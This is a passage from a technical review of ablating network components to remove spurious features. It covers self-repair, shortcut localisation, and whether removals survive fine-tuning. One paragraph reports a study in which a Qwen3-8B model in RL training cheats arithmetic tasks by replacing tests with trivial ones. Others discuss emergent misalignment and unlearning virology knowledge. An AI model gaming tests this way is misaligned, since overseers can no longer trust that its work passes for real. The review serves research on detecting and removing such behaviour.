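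The cancelling neurons are active before anything is ablated, so self-repair may not be a reaction to ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it mostly isn't. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer.

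Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers changed their activation in steps. At each step they measured how much a later part of the network, such as a neuron or a single direction in a head's output, contributed to the answer:

contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the original neurons have their normal activation, 0 when they no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the value for the opposite answer. With a = 0.1 and γ = −0.4, a later neuron contributes −0.3 in the intact network (λ = 1) and 0.1 once the signal is gone (λ = 0). The later neuron opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so this change doesn't require a mechanism that switches on after the ablation.

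Of 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the 81 parts because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. If the result holds more widely, a researcher could find many of the compensating parts before ablating anything.

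### Consequences for removing a spurious feature

The two ways of ablating a component can give opposite results when later components depend on it. In this example, head A adds 1.5 in favour of "waterbird" on a water background, and a later component B behaves in one of three ways.

| Behaviour of component B | Background effect, intact | A's term removed from the final sum | A zeroed in the forward pass |
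|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adds 1.0 only when A is missing | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Subtracts 0.6 while A is active | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |

If B always adds 1.0, neither edit is enough, because B carries the cue independently of A. If B is a backup, direct-contribution ablation removes the cue completely, while forward-pass ablation leaves most of it. If B partly cancels A, bypassing self-repair with direct-contribution ablation overcorrects, because B still subtracts 0.6 and water now counts against "waterbird".

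Most of the CLIP edits described earlier, including TextSpan's and Locate-Then-Correct's, change only the final sum, so self-repair can't explain any dependence on the background that remained afterward. That dependence must come from the components the researchers left in place. TextSpan's edit removed only about half of ViT-L's dependence, so the unselected components evidently carried much of the cue.

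In COAR-Edit and the pruning methods for language models, later components can change their outputs in response to an ablation. COAR also computes its scores from forward-pass ablations, so the scores already include some of this compensation. DiffHeads is more vulnerable to self-repair because it scores heads by what they add to the residual stream, then zeroes them while the model runs. Self-repair might be one reason its selected heads had so little effect in Alam's replication, but the experiment didn't test this.

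As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have measured self-repair of a spurious feature directly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed a closely related question as open: whether the Hydra effect also occurs for features inside a network. The 2026 experiments come closer in method, but they concern judgements of truth, the name task and general image recognition. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected that other components carried information about the text in their X-rays, but didn't test whether those components changed after the ablation.

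The measurement would be simple on Waterbirds. Let D be the average change in the "waterbird" margin when one replaces a land background with water behind the same bird, and let d be the selected heads' direct share of D. If nothing reacts, zeroing the heads should leave D − d. If it leaves D′ instead, then

self-repair of the cue = D′ − (D − d)

Suppose D is 1.7 and d is 1.5, so 0.2 should remain after ablation. If 0.9 remains instead, other components were already supplying 0.2, and self-repair has added 0.7. Repeating the test with the normalisation scale fixed would show how much of the 0.7 comes from rescaling. Ablating random heads from the same layers would show whether self-repair compensates more for background heads than for others.

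### Where networks learn shortcuts

Removing every copy of a cue may not give a network good worst-group accuracy, because the network may never have learned to use the right features properly. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied this by training parts of a network on different data. In one version of Waterbirds, the background was unrelated to the bird, while in another it matched the bird in more than 99% of the images.

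They divided each network into six consecutive blocks, the last of which is the final linear layer. They then trained some blocks on the clean images and the others on the skewed ones, and tested the result on clean images. This gave two measures for any group of blocks:

- Spurious feature encoding is how far errors fall, compared with a fully skewed network, when these blocks learn from clean images and the rest from skewed ones.
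- Core feature forgetting is how far errors rise, compared with a fully clean network, when these blocks learn from skewed images and the rest from clean ones. A core feature is one that predicts the label on clean data, such as the shape of the bird.

A ResNet-18 made errors on 2.1% of the test images after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The table shows the percentage of this difference that each block accounts for as one adds blocks to the group from first to last.

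| Block | Spurious feature encoding | Core feature forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.4 | 67.0 |

Encoding is spread over the first five blocks, while nearly all of the forgetting happens in the last two. The same broad pattern appeared in three other architectures and with two other cues, a watermark in the corner of an image and gender in CelebA. For gender, the fifth block accounted for about 60% of the encoding in every architecture, while networks usually encoded the watermark earlier.

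In a ResNet-18 trained on watermarked images, no single block explained the shortcut. When the researchers measured the effect of forgetting one block at a time, the six increases in errors added up to only 11% of the increase from forgetting the blocks together. As with the two water signals, testing one part at a time missed most of the joint effect.

This doesn't contradict the finding that COAR-Edit could remove most of a cue's influence by ablating at most 1% of the filters. A block contains many filters, and a few important ones could be spread over several blocks. Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured how training on skewed data affects each block, rather than how much the finished network depends on that block.

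The forgetting is a more serious limit on ablation. In the ResNet-18, training only the final layer on clean images would avoid about two thirds of the extra errors, so the earlier blocks still supply much of the information about the bird. Ablation can stop the background from outweighing that information, but it can't retrain the final layer to use it better or recover bird features that the earlier blocks failed to learn. This may partly explain why COAR-Edit's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls short of the best results from Group DRO, which trains the whole network.

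## Whether the removal survives fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a network after editing it, for example to adapt it to a hospital's X-rays or a company's documents. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can undo an ablation that worked well at first. Durability is the extent to which a removed feature stays removed after fine-tuning. Self-repair is a separate problem because it happens as soon as the edited network runs, without any change in the weights.

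### Four cases of further training

Durability depends partly on the new data. The table gives three possibilities for a Waterbirds network whose background components someone has ablated.

| New data | Example | Effect of using the background |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water | Does not lower the training loss on average |
| Correlation still holds | 95% of the birds appear on their usual background | Lowers the loss on most images |
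| Removed concept rewarded | The new task is to name the background | Lowers the loss on every image |

If the ablation stays in place during fine-tuning, the ablated components can't carry the spurious cue, but other components can learn it. If the ablation is lifted and the original weights are still there, the model immediately relies on the cue again.

Many edits set weights to zero without freezing them. Suppose a neuron adds a × max(0, w · x) to the output, where w holds its incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. The gradient for a depends on the neuron's activation, and the gradient for w depends on a. If the edit zeroes only a, training can make it grow again. If it zeroes both a and w, neither receives a gradient and the neuron stays off, although other neurons may still learn the cue.

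Measuring durability requires an unedited network that gets the same fine-tuning. With worst-group accuracy as the measure,

durability = (edited, fine-tuned − unedited, fine-tuned) / (edited − unedited)

Suppose an edit raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80%. After identical fine-tuning, the edited network scores 71% and the unedited one 66%. The edit's advantage has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so its durability is 25%. If we compared the edited network only with the original 60%, it would look as if 11 points had survived.

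The control matters because ordinary fine-tuning can change a bias score a lot. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) reports that when BERT was fine-tuned on film reviews without any debiasing, one association score fell from 0.542 to −0.033 and another rose from 0.035 to 1.200.

The formula can also mislead if fine-tuning on balanced data raises the unedited network to 80% as well, because durability is then zero even though the cue never came back. Researchers should therefore also swap the background behind the same bird and check whether the network's answer changes.

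### Relearning a concept that the task requires

The best-known experiment on relearning used data that rewarded the removed concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then tried to remove the concept of a location. They ranked every neuron by

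score = | mean activation on location words − mean activation on other words |

and set the weights of the top half of all neurons to zero. Finally, they trained the pruned models on the same task again. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right and has a maximum of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
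|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, the last layer held 22% of the neurons most sensitive to locations, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and layer 4 held the most, at 20%. In DistilGPT2 the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, while in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across layers. These shares come from ranking neurons within each model, so they describe where the concept is but not how much of it returned.

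Neurons that picked up the concept had often represented something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it also responded to "Bronze" again. To predict where a cue will return, a researcher could therefore start with the components that represent related things.

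The experiment provides less evidence about removing a particular concept. Pruning half of the neurons in DistilBERT cut F1 by 95% for locations and by 96% for names of all kinds, so it seems to have destroyed name recognition in general. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the supposed location neurons. Lo and colleagues regard the slower recovery after random pruning as evidence that their ranking found something special, but the model also had more damage to recover from.

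The retraining data consisted of sentences with locations marked in them, and no model can mark locations without some notion of a location. The result shows that training can quickly make the remaining neurons take over a concept, but not that a model would relearn a spurious feature from data in which the feature is useless.

### Why training tends to find a shortcut again

If the fine-tuning data still contain the spurious correlation, using the background lowers the loss on most images, even though the task is to classify birds. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network trained from scratch can learn such a cue before it learns the harder combination of inputs that determines the label. In their setting, the cue is one of d inputs and disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples.

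Because the cue predicts the label by itself, it has a head start of roughly a factor of √d over the correct combination, ignoring logarithms. The theorem shows that the cue still dominates after about as many examples as the network would need to learn the combination without the cue. This requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions must be very rare.

An edited network has already learned a good deal about the task, and a simplified, single-neuron version of their equations suggests how much this matters. Let m be the margin that the bird contributes to the right answer and s the amount that the background adds or subtracts. Apart from a scale factor, the push to increase s is

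push = (1 − λ) ψ(−(m + s)) − λ ψ(−(m − s))

where ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The first term comes from images whose background matches the bird, and the second from the exceptions. Right after a perfect ablation, s is 0 and the push is (1 − 2λ) ψ(−m).

| Share of exceptions, λ | Margin from the bird, m | Push towards the background |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.016 |
| 50% (neutral data) | Any | 0 |

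Fine-tuning pushes a network that can't recognise birds to relearn the background about 28 times as strongly as one that recognises them confidently. An edit that damages bird recognition therefore also makes the removal less likely to last, because the background becomes more useful during later training.

Fine-tuning would still push the network to use the background, however. If m stayed at 4, the background's contribution would grow to about 1.5 and stop. The network would depend on the background again but still classify most of the exceptions correctly, since 1.5 is too little to outweigh 4. Worst-group accuracy could therefore stay high while the network relearned the cue.

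When exceptions are more common, even a new network may not end up relying on the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger values of λ, the network eventually learned the correct combination, but the shortcut remained in a separate group of neurons. This separation would suit component ablation, which LaBonte and Muthukumar didn't try.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a different account. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies. The example can mainly strengthen either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

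A strategy works best when the other examples follow it too, so the game has two stable outcomes. Early in training, for instance, their formulas can give these payoffs:

| Strategy | Others follow the core feature | Others follow the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.1 | −0.55 |
| Shortcut | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each example gains the most when all examples follow the core feature. But if the other examples are evenly split between the two features, an example gains 0.6 on average by following the shortcut and only about 0.28 by following the core feature. Under the assumptions of this analysis, training on the whole dataset at once leads to reliance on the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches moves training towards the core feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour.

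Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network trains on batches and still ends up relying on the shortcut. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires very large batches and a nearly perfect shortcut, whereas Li and colleagues assume from the start that the network has separate parts for the two features. Neither theory covers a network with ablated components. Together, they give some reason to vary the batch size and the share of examples where the shortcut fails when testing whether the removal lasts.

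### Debiased language models after fine-tuning

The closest tests come from language models debiased by training rather than by ablation. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased seven versions of BERT and similar models, each in three ways. One method trains the model's vectors to be perpendicular to gender directions, another trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, and the third increases dropout.

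All three methods lowered bias scores before fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: predicting occupations from Bias in Bios, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Debiasing generally reduced bias on the similarity task, but on the other two tasks it often left the fine-tuned models more biased than they would have been without it.

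Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias in two of the models every 500 fine-tuning steps, up to 5,500. It rose on all three tasks in both the original and the debiased models. They conclude that the models relearn bias from the new data, which contain many more masculine than feminine words. Models relearned less bias on the similarity task, possibly because it has only about 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for the biography task.

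The rising curves are weaker evidence than they seem. At the start of fine-tuning, the classifier on top of the model has learned nothing, so it can't yet recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. A gap will usually appear as it learns the task, even if the model underneath hasn't changed. The comparison with the original models is more informative, and the debiased models had no consistent advantage over them.

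*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) varied the amount of bias in the fine-tuning data. In most cases, fine-tuning made the debiased model more biased. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the data, and that if the data contain social bias, the fine-tuned model will be at least as biased as the debiased model it started from.

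Fine-tuning may not always undo debiasing. *What Changed?* (2022) found that the effects of debiasing grew stronger after fine-tuning to detect toxic text, but a second measure of bias didn't confirm this. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) found that debiased models did about as well as ordinary ones on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, and suggests that they relearned task information that debiasing had removed. Fine-tuning may therefore restore both the useful information lost during removal and the spurious cue.

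### Ablating a concept during training

One response is to keep the ablation on during fine-tuning. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, a researcher identifies directions for an unwanted concept and projects them out of the residual stream throughout training. The model can't use those directions, so training has to lower the loss some other way.

The main test concerns emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, as if it had learned a malicious character along with the coding task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare several remedies in a 32-billion-parameter model in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The task score is the percentage of code completions that are insecure, which was 39.9% before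 fine-tuning. Misalignment is measured as the percentage of coherent answers that are misaligned.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Blocking a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Blocking a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
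| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

With directions from principal components, concept ablation cut misaligned answers to an eighth and kept about 83% of the task-score gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The method operates during training, so these scores appear to describe the model after the ablation is lifted. If so, the effect persists without the ablation, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would survive further training without the ablation.

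Blocking a direction during fine-tuning may stop working as training continues. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked weight updates along a labelled direction associated with misaligned answers, instead of ablating activations. Misalignment was rare after one epoch but had largely returned after two, even though the block was still in place. They attribute this to the model learning new directions for the same character.

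Their own method, GRASP, first fine-tunes a copy of the model normally. For each weight matrix, it takes the strongest single component of the change, described by an output direction u and an input direction v of length one. It discards the copy and fine-tunes the original model again, replacing each gradient g with

g′ = g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ

This keeps what the model had already learned along these directions but prevents training from adding to it. Misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs while the task score rose. The method assumes that the unwanted feature causes the strongest change in the weights, which may not hold if the task changes them more.

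Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring cue. They fine-tuned a small model on financial advice posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose only to 0.397, and with a version of concept ablation that used GRASP's directions it rose to 0.459, so concept ablation prevented only about a tenth of the drift. All the fine-tuned models also gave worse financial advice than the original model, so this data was a poor choice for teaching the task.

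*PEFTDebias* (2023) trains a small set of extra parameters to reduce bias, then freezes them while the rest of the model learns a new task. Freezing keeps these parameters from changing, but the other weights can still learn the bias from the new data.

These results don't transfer directly to a network that already relies on a cue. Suppose that on a misleading image the bird adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and the background subtracts 2.0. With the background ablated during fine-tuning, the bird's contribution grows to 3.0. Lifting the ablation restores the background's −2.0, but the total is now 1.0, so the network answers correctly. Accuracy has improved and may stay improved, although the network depends on the background as much as before.

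### Training a feature into removable parameters

Ranking components after training can miss some that carry a feature. Gradient routing avoids the ranking by choosing before training where the network will store the feature. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add neurons to a network, direct the updates from selected examples or words mainly to those neurons, and delete the added neurons after training.

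*Gradient Routing* tests whether removal survives fine-tuning, using a small language model trained on children's stories. The material to remove is stories that mention forests or trees. After the removal, the model was retrained on 64 such stories. When every forest story was labelled, a model that had never seen any of them was the hardest to retrain. When only some were labelled, gradient routing resisted retraining better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but it made the model worse at other stories.

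Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, so learning the same thing in the rest of the network would reduce the training loss by less.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology and then deleted the chosen neurons. Loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and even more, by 1.94, on ordinary text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology texts. Afterwards, loss was above its original level by 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on ordinary text. Some of the removal survived, but nearly 90% of the initial rise in virology loss had gone.

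Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the result selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training treats three sets of articles differently:

1. Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved parameters.
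2. A tenth of the other articles pass through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
3. The remaining articles update everything as usual.

After training, they zeroed the reserved parameters. They then trained all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything.

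| How the model lost its knowledge of biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its representations | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology and related sciences | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Any capable network will eventually learn a concept that its training rewards, so the fairest way to judge durability is to compare against a network that never learned the concept. By that standard, selective gradient masking did as well as anyone could reasonably expect. However, it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance, and the model was tiny compared with current ones. Shilov and colleagues didn't test a model with ranked components ablated after normal training, which might have behaved more like RMU.

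In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to much larger models. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but the model could also pass by cheating, for example by replacing the test with a trivial one. When an imperfect detector flagged a cheat, only one removable set of added neurons learned from it. The trained model cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts, and deleting those neurons reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. When the model was trained without this routing, deleting the neurons left cheating at about 22%. Ward and colleagues don't report whether cheating returns if the model is trained again after the deletion.

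Routing is hard to apply to some spurious features because it sorts whole examples or words. It might work for gendered words in a biography, but every Waterbirds image contains both a bird and a background, so routing the whole image would send information about both to the same place.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have ablated ranked components to remove a spurious feature, fine-tuned the network itself, and then measured worst-group accuracy or bias again. Marks and colleagues retrained a classifier on biased data after removing gender latents, but they kept the language model frozen and the latents ablated.

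The experiment would be fairly cheap on Waterbirds:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the usual data and ablate the filters that COAR-Edit selects.
2. Prepare three comparison networks: the unedited one, one with random filters from the same layers ablated, and one trained from the start on balanced data.
3. Fine-tune a copy of each on neutral images, on images with the original correlation, and on the task of naming the background.
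4. Repeat the runs for the two ablated networks with the ablation held in place and with the zeroed weights free to change.
5. At regular intervals, measure accuracy in each group and swap the background behind the same birds. For the background task, count the steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy.
6. Rank the filters again at the end to see which ones now carry the background.

The edit would be usefully durable if the network stayed insensitive to the background after fine-tuning on neutral images, and if it relearned the background from skewed images no faster than the network trained on balanced data learned it. If it relearned the background much faster, the ablation probably suppressed the cue but left most of the learned information about it in the network. If the cue returned with the ablation still in place, other filters must have started carrying it, and the final ranking would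 show which ones.

Until someone runs this test, it is safer to finish all training before ablating anything. Yeo and colleagues used that order when they applied Locate-Then-Correct after Just Train Twice. But each new round of training requires new scores and another edit, which is little work for CLIP's attention heads but a lot with COAR.
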